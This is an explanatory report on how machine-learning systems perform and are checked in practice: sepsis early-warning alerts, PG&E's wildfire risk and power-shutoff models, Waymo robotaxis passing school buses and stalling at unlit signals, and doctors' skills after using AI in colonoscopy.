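The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed, has better evidence of helping patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. When clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner.

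TREWS and version 1 of the Epic model differ in how they were developed and are used. Nurses and intensive care doctors gave sustained input on TREWS, and its designers fitted it to ward work from the start. It also helps staff manage treatment after the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which draws on interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS daily, reports that at one 285-bed hospital the system replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. Version 1 of the Epic model gave hospitals a score and left them to work out who should respond and how. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* considers the clinicians' involvement a major reason for TREWS's better results, but it concedes that training data, prediction targets and institutional support also differed.

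The two systems are also hard to compare because the evidence for them differs. Most studies of the Epic model test whether its scores match a definition of sepsis. The TREWS study measured whether patients survived, which is the outcome that matters to hospitals. But its 3.3-point difference is between prompt and slow responses at hospitals that all had TREWS, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the system. Response times were also not randomly assigned. Doctors may respond late when a ward is overloaded or a case is confusing, and both could raise mortality regardless of the alert. Statistical adjustment can help only with differences that the hospital has recorded.

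*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured patient outcomes or care after a model went into use. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it.

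Simpler alerts may also help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies of various kinds of sepsis alert, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced one. To find out what a learned model adds, a hospital should therefore compare it with a basic rule as well as with no alert.

Version 2 of the Epic model has no such results yet. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. They would have liked to run both versions side by side without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital about to replace one version with another could introduce the new one ward by ward, in random order. Every ward would have alerts throughout, and the hospital could compare time to antibiotics and deaths between wards with the new version and wards with the old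 one.

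## Wildfire risk scores at a California power company

A power company may not learn for years that it has underestimated a line's fire risk, because a worn line can stand that long before it starts a fire. A hospital, by comparison, usually learns within days whether a patient without an alert had sepsis.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, uses machine-learning models for two kinds of decision about its power lines. On dry, windy days, it decides where to switch off the power so that a falling branch or a broken wire can't start a wildfire. It also makes multi-year plans for which lines to inspect, where to clear trees and which lines to bury. For both, PG&E combines the chance of a fire with a measure of how bad the fire would be, but it uses separate models. An error in the multi-year plans can send crews to the wrong places for years,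 whereas an error in a shutoff decision lasts about as long as the wind.

### Switching off the power within hours

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) describes the calculation behind a shutoff on 17 and 18 May. For the local distribution lines, it has five steps:

1. The weather has to meet minimum conditions, including sustained wind above 19 mph, relative humidity below 30% and dry vegetation.
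2. One model estimates the chance that the weather will cause an outage at a given place and hour. A second estimates the chance that such an outage will start a fire. Their product is called Ignition Probability Weather (IPW).
3. Another model, the Fire Potential Index (FPI), estimates the probability that a fire starting there will become large or catastrophic.
4. The company multiplies IPW by FPI. It raises the result where inspectors have left a tag, which is an open request to repair equipment or deal with a tree.
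5. If the score is above 6 on the company's own scale, the lines there become candidates for a shutoff.

Suppose the chance of an outage is 5%, the chance that it starts a fire is 4%, and the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic is 25%. The combined chance is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.25, or one in 2,000. The company would then convert this figure to its scale. The threshold of 6 marks a level of danger, unlike the confidence thresholds at nuclear plants, which mark a level of certainty in a model's output.

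A place can also qualify without a high score. Technosylva, a wildfire modelling company, simulates fires across the territory every three hours. If a simulated fire spreads faster than about 0.4 mph with flames over 10 feet long, PG&E may cut the power even where a fault is unlikely. This is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on IPW, which could be too low. The company normally acts only if more than 140 map cells of 0.7 square kilometres each qualify, roughly 100 square kilometres in total. A meteorologist then briefs a company officer, who makes the decision.

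Both parts of IPW are machine-learned. PG&E has trained the outage model on more than 650,000 outages since 2008 and updates it every year. FPI is also machine-learned, according to PG&E slides. So are the estimates of moisture in vegetation, which Poppe (2021), the company's chief executive, described in a letter to the state regulator. Technosylva's simulations use physical equations, and people set the thresholds after testing them against decades of weather data. The May report lists FPI as version 5.0, but it lists IPW as 5.0 in one diagram and 5.5 in another. An engineer trying to reproduce an IPW score from that day would first have to find out which version produced it.

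### Ranking lines over years

The long-term ranking comes from another model, which PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes. It estimates risk over a whole fire season, from June to November:

*risk = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage) × consequence*

Version 4 has 23 models of what might go wrong. Fourteen cover equipment, such as transformers and fuses, and nine cover contact with things such as branches, squirrels, balloons and vehicles. One more model estimates how likely each kind of outage is to start a fire.

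The consequence model, also version 4, estimates acres burned, buildings damaged and deaths, and a formula combines these into one value. Like the probability model, it uses machine learning. It is trained on past fires and uses Technosylva's simulations as an input. The company adjusts the result for how easily people could escape and how well firefighters could respond.

PG&E adds up the risk along each stretch of line, called a circuit segment, divides it by the miles of overhead wire, and ranks the segments by the result. Planners consider the ranking along with expert judgement, budgets and crew availability when they choose where to bury lines, replace poles or clear trees. The ranking also helps determine which equipment inspectors check the following year, and whether they check it from the ground or the air. A few assets have no score because their records are incomplete.

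### A 20% error in one input

The five segments below are invented. The consequence figures are points on an arbitrary scale.

| Segment | Outages per mile per season | Chance that an outage starts a fire | Consequence | True risk per mile | True rank | Rank with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2.5% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 2% | 800 | 9.6 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.30 | 3% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 3 | 2 |
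| D | 0.50 | 2% | 850 | 8.5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.20 | 2% | 2,000 | 8.0 | 5 | 4 |

Segment B has old wooden crossarms, and the model underestimates its outages by 20%, at 0.48 per mile instead of 0.60. This lowers B's score from 9.6 to 7.7 and its rank from second to last. If the company can afford to work on three segments, it chooses A, C and D. Even a 12% underestimate would have excluded B.

The ranking also determines how much the company learns about each segment. Suppose inspectors visit the top three every year and the other two every third year. B and D each have ten weak crossarms, and on each visit the inspectors find 30% of those they have not yet found. After three years, they have recorded about seven on D and three on B. A model trained on these records would rate D's condition as much worse than B's.

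PG&E's models have some protection against this because they are trained largely on outages, which the company hears about whether or not an inspector has visited. But the correction is slow. If B is ten miles long, it has about six outages a season, while the model predicts 4.8. The count varies by about two either way by chance, so the difference would take about 13 seasons to become clear. At the rates in the table, B would start one or two fires in that time. The company could find the error sooner by pooling data from all the segments with old crossarms, as the refinery in the first section could have done with its thirty vessels.

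B's low rank can also affect shutoffs. An open tag raises the shutoff score, and inspectors can tag only defects they have found. On a windy day, D might exceed the threshold because of its tags, while B, which has the same crossarms but was not inspected, stays just below it and keeps its power. The slow model's error would then have caused an error in the fast one.

### What the reviews found

PG&E's results show how much a ranking can change between versions. In version 3, 10,000 miles of line accounted for 80% of the risk in the state's high fire-threat districts. In version 4, that share of the risk was spread over about 14,500 miles (the documentation gives both 14,600 and 14,400). Version 3 placed much of the risk in the western Sierra Nevada, particularly in El Dorado County. Version 4 lowered the relative risk there and raised it in the coastal mountains.

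PG&E attributes most of the change to the consequence model, especially the new adjustments for escape and firefighting. Some of the change therefore reflects a decision about what to count rather than error. The company adds that plans based on an older version do not become outdated. This is fair for finished work, since a buried line in the Sierra is safer under either version. It is less convincing for the order of the work, because a coastal line that should have come early may have waited for years. Internal PG&E slides about the 2021 program show that the top 100 line sections had also shifted significantly between two earlier models. Strengthening a line took 12 to 18 months, so the ranking could change before crews had finished.

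The consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) reviewed version 4 and found "considerable improvement" over earlier versions. It also told PG&E to justify the simplifications in the consequence model and to make the results more stable by including uncertainty. These findings come from PG&E's documentation, so the company chose which passages to quote. The advice on uncertainty is sound. If every score in the table above could be wrong by 20%, the five segments would be nearly tied, and inspecting all five would make more sense than dropping the last two.

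A state body has been more critical. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a final staff draft, asks whether utility models can represent fires like those in Los Angeles in January 2025, which killed 31 people. It raises several problems with the consequence estimates:

- Estimates of how fast a fire spreads are wrong by 37% on average, even with updated descriptions of the vegetation.
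- PG&E itself reports a "poor correlation" between simulated fires and the number of structures that real fires destroyed.
- The equations behind the simulations come from laboratory fires in winds equivalent to about 30 mph outdoors. Gusts in Los Angeles came close to 100 mph.
- PG&E's planning model uses 571 of the worst weather days from 2003 to 2022, so it can't include conditions that first occurred later.

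An error in a simulated fire's speed can produce a larger error in its area, because area grows with the square of distance. If the fire keeps its shape but spreads 37% too far, it covers 88% more ground. PG&E limits the effect by using spread and flame length only to help classify places as potentially destructive or not, so an error matters only if it changes a place's class.

Technosylva objected that its models capture wind-driven fires particularly well, and that researchers consider an error of about 35% reasonable. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board replied that this accuracy may be good enough for operations, where experts can correct a simulation against live data, but not for planning. It also pointed out that any wind above 18.6 mph counted as high in the study Technosylva cited.

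The board makes no recommendations for the shutoff models. It reasons that utilities feed them actual forecasts of extreme weather, and that how far a score exceeds the threshold may not change the decision. The second reason holds for scores far above the threshold, but it does not cover a place that scores 5.8 and should have scored 6.2.

For planning, the board wants utilities to compare rankings by average consequence with rankings by worst case, because the two can differ. Suppose one fire in 100 on a segment would cause 50,000 points of harm and the others 100 each, for an average of 599. A segment where every fire causes 700 points would rank higher by average consequence but lower by worst case.

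In June 2025 the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, which regulates PG&E's wildfire plans, listed 12 critical issues in the company's plan for 2026 to 2028. One was that the plan did not properly represent how PG&E prioritises projects. According to its response, PG&E then re-sorted its table of the riskiest segments by risk per mile. Dividing by length can change the order a lot. For example, a two-mile segment with 10 risk points a mile ranks above a 20-mile segment with 5 points a mile, even though the shorter segment has 20 points in total and the longer one has 100.

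Energy Safety (2026) approved the plan on 5 February. According to its announcement, PG&E intends to use machine learning to assess the condition of equipment, which will produce another set of scores for the company to check.

### Crews that did not follow the ranking

The best-known official action about PG&E's rankings came in April 2021, when the California Public Utilities Commission put the company into the first of six steps of enhanced oversight because of its tree-clearing work, not an error in a model. According to CPUC (2021), PG&E had not sufficiently prioritised clearing trees along its highest-risk lines in 2020. The draft of CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021) acknowledges that PG&E ranked its lines by risk, but says that its work did not reflect the ranking.

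PG&E's crews cleared trees along about 1,800 miles of line that year, Courthouse News reported. Less than 5% of this work was on the 20 highest-risk lines under any of the company's rankings, according to Lake County News' *CPUC places PG&E into enhanced oversight process*. In one ranking, the top 20 lines accounted for 59 miles, nearly 20 of which were on a single line. PG&E therefore could not have explained the shortfall by saying its crews used a different list.

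The commission required a corrective plan and a progress report every 90 days. In December 2022 it determined that PG&E had completed the corrective actions (CPUC 2022).

A check of this kind compares the work with the ranking. It would have missed the error in the invented example, where crews went to A, C and D as the model advised and left B's crossarms in place. To find that error, somebody has to compare the ranking with what later happens on the lines, such as outages, ignitions and defects, including on lines that rank low. Crews might also skip A because the access road is washed out, which would not show that the model is wrong.

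The two problems also interact. An error in the ranking could do little harm while crews largely ignored it, but it directs far more of the work once a regulator makes the company follow the ranking closely. Planners still need some freedom to depart from the list, since an experienced forester may know about trees that the model has missed. They should record their reasons so that others can later tell whether a departure was a sensible correction or a convenient shortcut.

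### What patrols find after a shutoff

Before PG&E restores power, its crews patrol the lines for damage. After the shutoff in May 2026, when gusts reached 73 mph, they found a broken crossarm, a broken insulator, a ground wire that had come off its pole, and a balloon on a line. PG&E counts the first three as damage and the balloon as a hazard, meaning something that could have caused damage or a fire if the line had been live. After a second shutoff on 15 July, the patrols found nothing, according to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026).

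Patrols are the most direct test of a shutoff, but they find damage, which would not always have started a fire. If each of the four findings in May had a 5% chance of starting a fire, and each fire had a 20% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophic fire would have been about 4%. Both percentages are assumptions, although 20% is also the lowest FPI value at which PG&E considers a shutoff.

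A shutoff may have been necessary even if patrols find no damage afterward. Live wires can spark when they slap together in the wind, or when a branch brushes one and blows away. With the power off, the same contact may leave no trace. Patrols can also find damage that was there before the wind. PG&E describes its findings only as likely to be wind-related, and one of the damaged poles had a bird's nest on it.

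PG&E's report on the May shutoff also includes simulations of the fires that might have started at the four places. Technosylva did similar work for the commission after a shutoff in October 2019. It described such simulations as a glimpse of "what may have been", and said that fully understanding a shutoff's effects requires further analysis. The simulations assume that a fire starts, but whether one would have started is uncertain. They also come from the company whose simulations helped justify the May shutoff, so an error in them could make both the decision and its review look right.

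A better test would include lines that scored just below the threshold and stayed on. If those lines had many faults or fires in the same wind, the threshold was probably too high. If they had hardly any, the company may be cutting off more people than it needs to. The company could also use patrol findings to check whether the outage model predicted about the right amount of damage across the whole area. It would need to be careful when using those findings in later training, because a shutoff, like early treatment for sepsis, prevents some of the events that the model is supposed to predict.

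### Customers without power

The May shutoff cut power to 4,583 customers, including 232 in the Medical Baseline program, which is for people whose health needs make them depend on electricity. It also affected 220 critical facilities. In July, 5,186 customers lost power, including 151 in the medical program. PG&E counts meters, so the number of people was higher. It says that measures such as switching and temporary generators kept the power on for about 32,000 customers in May and 23,000 in July. A generator allowed one customer, who uses a wheelchair and keeps large animals, to stay at home in July.

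People need warning to charge batteries or leave, and a model can correctly identify a dangerous day too late for those who need the most time. In May, 24 customers received no notice before they lost power, and in July 16 received none. The July wind blew from the sea, and sea air is usually too moist for a shutoff. The forecast worsened so late that PG&E could not notify emergency services and other public safety partners 48 to 72 hours ahead, as it is supposed to.

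PG&E uses a Risk-Benefit Tool to compare the harm from a wildfire with the harm from a power shutoff. The tool estimates fire harm from the people and buildings that a simulated fire would reach, and shutoff harm from the number of customers affected and the length of the outage. It converts the shutoff figures into expected deaths using a rate from past blackouts, including the one in New York in 2003, and gives extra weight to customers such as those in the medical program. A ratio of fire harm to shutoff harm above one favours a shutoff. In May, all 31 circuits had ratios above one.

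The inputs PG&E lists for the tool do not include the chance that a fire will start. If the tool leaves this out, a ratio above one shows only that the fire would be worse than the outage. Suppose a fire would do 100 units of harm and the outage 5, which gives a ratio of 20. If the chance of that fire were one in 50, the expected harm from the fire would be 2 units and the ratio 0.4, so the outage would do more harm than it prevented.

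The tool's output doesn't bind PG&E. The company warns that the eight-hour simulations can significantly understate the harm from a fire, and its meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even if the tool's output weighs against one. This discretion is reasonable because fires can burn for weeks, but it leaves the tool better able to support a shutoff than to prevent one.

Evidence about the fires avoided is limited. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025) found no strong trend in the number of fires or ignitions from power lines in California, but it found fewer ignitions in the high fire-threat districts. It also noted that gaps in the data made independent analysis difficult. The decline in those districts is consistent with the utilities' work helping. But besides shutting off power, utilities clear trees, strengthen lines and use more sensitive cut-off switches there, so nobody can tell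 from these figures how many ignitions the shutoffs prevented.

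## Driverless taxis at school buses and unlit traffic signals

PG&E can only estimate how many fires its shutoffs prevent. When a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus, however, a camera on the bus may film it, so people outside the company can count these errors. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted them in 2025 and found that one company's taxis repeated the mistake week after week.

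The company was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars use an *automated driving system*, a set of sensors and software that does all the driving within approved areas, with nobody at the wheel. In unclear situations, the software can send a question to remote staff. The cars share software and remote staff, so a weakness in either can affect hundreds of cars in the same week, or even the same hour.

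### What the bus cameras recorded

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting students off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and down the other side past the stop arm, the folding sign that means traffic must wait. A local television station showed the video. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It knew of one incident but considered earlier ones very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

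The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its own bus footage. The district has had cameras on 519 buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The video showed 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

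The district did not know about these errors until somebody watched the video. There had been no crashes, and a bus driver watching children has little time to note which cars go past.

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), demanded that the company keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. This would in effect have narrowed Waymo's operating conditions by time of day. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined.

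### How a better-behaved car came to pass a bus

Waymo gave its explanation in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The error involved two parts of the software:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. One part of the software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do. A release dated 20 August had changed how it made these predictions.
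3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. An older feature, which keeps Waymo's cars from holding up such vehicles, then made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Engineers who tested only the predictions could have missed the problem, because it appeared when another part of the software acted on those predictions. A management-of-change review therefore has to cover everything that uses a changed output.

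Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the filing lists 3,067 affected vehicles. All of them had the defect, which makes this a clear case of common-cause failure. It has happened to the same fleet since. In May 2026 Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall because its software might let vehicles drive onto flooded roads. In June it reported another recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

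When a whole fleet has the same software fault, one correction can fix every car, and faster than a carmaker could repair 3,000 sets of brakes. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced the cause while studying a rise in such events. The company began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after that first case.

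On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. By then every affected car had the new software, and Waymo owned them all, so the recall formally recorded the fix but required no further work on the cars.

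### Violations after the fix

Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Five more violations followed by 20 November. Some cars didn't get the update until the 17th, so the old software may explain part of this, but it can't explain what came next. The district's count reached 24 by mid-January. (Education Week (2026) gives 23 for later that month.)

That is five violations in eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The fix may well have helped, but these figures aren't enough to establish that, because the eight weeks included school holidays. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations in the other five, and chance alone would bring the number down to five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

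The recalled fault appears to have been only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools had counted nine by late January. Their count goes back to May 2025, three months before the faulty release, so something else must have caused the earliest of them.

One later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered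 "No", and the car drove past the bus.

The software had correctly stopped the car, but a human check reversed that decision. An update that makes the car more likely to wait does not help if a person can mistakenly tell it there is no reason to. The incident also happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive.

Waymo had tried to learn more about the buses by running a test with the district, using seven buses and two Waymo cars, but further violations followed, according to School Transportation News. Such a test is useful for collecting examples of flashing lights, but it doesn't reproduce conditions like those on 12 January, when other drivers were passing the bus on a busy road and an agent in another state had to answer a question about it.

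A fix of this kind needs a check in ordinary traffic. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses a week. About 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below one in 1,000, so a week or two of driving might be enough. But if the software fails to recognise a bus, its log may not show the encounter, and a review of the log would find nothing wrong. The cameras on the buses, however, film the car whether or not its software has recognised the bus. Waymo and the district could match the district's record of stops with the positions of Waymo's cars and have people watch the video of every match.

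NHTSA asked for much of the information that such a check would need. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, what part remote staff played, and how Waymo had learned of each incident. The NTSB opened a separate investigation on 23 January. It can't enforce anything, but Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026) notes that companies usually adopt its recommendations. By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

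On 9 November 2026, a year after Waymo's fix, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the cases Austin has published happened before then, so NHTSA has presumably either learned of others or left out some of the early ones.

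Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence than the company's assurance of the previous November, because it covers several months of school and relies on cameras that Waymo does not own. However, a violation leads to a citation only if the bus has a working camera and someone reviews the footage.

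### Why a low rate per mile did not settle the matter

Waymo has a strong safety record despite the school bus incidents, none of which caused a collision. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) also reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

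Human drivers also often fail to stop for school buses. Five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. Waymo's cars accounted for 24 of the more than 7,000 violations recorded in Austin, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

The rate that matters is violations per stopped school bus. Dividing Austin's 1.5 violations a week by Waymo's two million miles a week gives less than one per million miles, but the violations come from one district and the mileage from the whole country. Most of those miles, such as those driven on a freeway at midnight, involve no stopped school bus. If Waymo's cars met 300 stopped buses a week in Austin (an invented figure), they would have passed one in every 200.

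The comparison with human drivers also lacks a count of encounters with stopped buses. Waymo's 24 violations are about one in 300 of the total. If its cars made up one in 100 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, their violation rate was about a third of the average. If they made up one in 1,000, it was more than three times the average. Waymo has said that it outperforms people in this situation, and it may be right, but the violation count alone can't show that.

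The district also argued that Waymo's cars kept reoffending, whereas about 98% of the drivers it cites are not caught again, according to FOX 7 Austin. The comparison is a little unfair, because a commuter who meets a few stopped buses a year has few chances to be caught twice, while a fleet meets them all day. The argument still has some merit, because a fine gives a person a reason to be careful next time, but a fine to Waymo changes nothing on the road until engineers have found the cause and installed a fix. Until then, every car with the same software may make the same mistake at the next bus.

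The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With no collisions in 24 violations, the collision rate could still be as high as about 12% per violation, at 95% confidence. The true rate is surely much lower, since Waymo's cars could still detect pedestrians and brake while passing a bus. But the law makes everyone wait because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where drivers and sensors can't see the child until late.

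Driverless cars can have an excellent crash rate averaged over all driving and still handle one situation badly, much as the corrosion model in the first section did well on every steel but one. Waymo's record is a good reason to let its cars carry passengers, but it provides little evidence about how they drive near children during the few hours a day the district was asking about.

### More than 7,000 unlit signals in San Francisco

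Waymo's remote staff could not respond fast enough during a power outage in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. A substation fire had cut the power in much of the city. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected some 130,000 customers, about 21,000 of whom still had no power on Sunday morning, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Videos that Fortune (2025) describes showed Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

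Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars are designed to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and the first to arrive goes first. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages. A signal that looks dark to a camera may have no power, or glare may be hiding a red light, and a person can help to tell which.

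That Saturday the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, so that is around seven crossings each, and the basic rule evidently worked most of the time. But many cars sent requests at once, which created a backlog, and the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo hasn't said how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited.

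The backlog may be only part of the explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. An onlooker could not tell a car with no connection from one waiting in a long queue, and Waymo's account mentions only the queue. If both happened, the outage cut some cars off from remote staff when the cars needed more help.

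### A queue that grows by 200 an hour

Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour. On a normal day they receive 80 an hour. A few cars wait briefly when several requests arrive together, but the staff always catch up. Then the power fails and the cars send 300 requests an hour. The staff can answer only 100, so the backlog grows by 200 an hour.

| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
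|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 200 | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 400 | 4 hours |
| 3 hours | 600 | 6 hours |

Each agent still takes the usual time to answer a request, so a manager who looked only at the time per answer would see nothing unusual.

The backlog can also outlast the outage. If the power returns after two hours and requests fall back to 80 an hour, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour, so clearing 400 cars would take 20 hours. But many of those cars could drive on once the signals worked, if the software can withdraw requests that no longer matter. It would help to find out before an outage whether it can.

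The model is too simple because it leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car sends no new requests, so requests would arrive more slowly as more of the fleet stopped. But a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, pointed to pictures of Waymo cars blocking one another. Staff may have to move one particular car before they can free the next, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case and answers requests in the order they arrive.

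Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car, because it takes a minute and other drivers can go around. The safety case tacitly assumes that help is available and that the rest of the street is moving. A power cut makes both assumptions false for every car in the area at once. Hundreds of stationary cars could then hold up fire engines and ambulances, a danger Axios raises for an earthquake or a fire.

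An operator can calculate this limit from the number of cars that could meet the same problem in an hour, the share that would ask for help, and the number of requests staff can answer. In the invented case, 3,000 crossings an hour, with one in ten leading to a request, produce the 300 requests. The operator could triple its staff, which is expensive for something that happens once a year, or reduce the share of crossings that lead to a request to below one in 30.

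It could also act on the length of the queue. A rule that stops new trips and sends cars to the kerb when 50 are waiting would take effect after 15 minutes in the table above. Waymo did suspend its service, tell its cars to pull over and then bring them back to their depots in waves, but not until Saturday evening, several hours after the power failed.

Waymo has chosen mainly to reduce the number of requests. It announced a fleet-wide update that gives its cars information about regional outages so they can cross unlit junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and to keep updating its training for police and fire crews, which more than 25,000 people had already taken.

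The update should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks, and after 7,000 successful crossings it is probably the right choice. But if the outage information is wrong for a district where the signals still have power, every car there will have the same false reason to treat a signal it can't read as a dead one. Waymo can test for that by feeding false outage reports to cars with a safety driver on board. It can test the queue by sending its remote staff a few hundred simulated requests when demand is low.

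## What happens to the people who check the AI

In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it because a person had given it the wrong answer. Most of the organisations in the earlier sections also rely on people to check the AI. Screeners review condition reports when a model's confidence is low, nurses respond to sepsis alerts, and a PG&E officer decides whether to switch off the power.

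There are good reasons to have a person make the final decision. People know things that the model's inputs leave out, such as what a patient wants or which road is washed out. They can reject a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it. A particular person also remains accountable, and so has a reason to get the decision right. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) lists knowledge of context and accountability among the differences between clinicians and software, but treats the point about context as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

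All this assumes that the person would notice a bad recommendation. To notice one, people must still be able to do the task themselves and must look at the evidence as well as the AI's answer. Medical researchers have tested both conditions.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

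Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software then switched itself on for some days and off for others. The team compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

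| | Before the software | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. The records would not reveal these errors, because a missed adenoma is recorded the same way as a healthy bowel. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

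The patients in the later group were slightly younger, though, and doctors find adenomas less often in people under 60 (15%) than in older people (36%). The age difference can't explain the whole fall, since even a ten-point drop in the share of older patients would lower the detection rate by only about two points. The later group also contained more men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group.

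A change in workload is harder to rule out. The centres did 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors had less screening to do, so they may not have been busier overall, but the new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had sped up.

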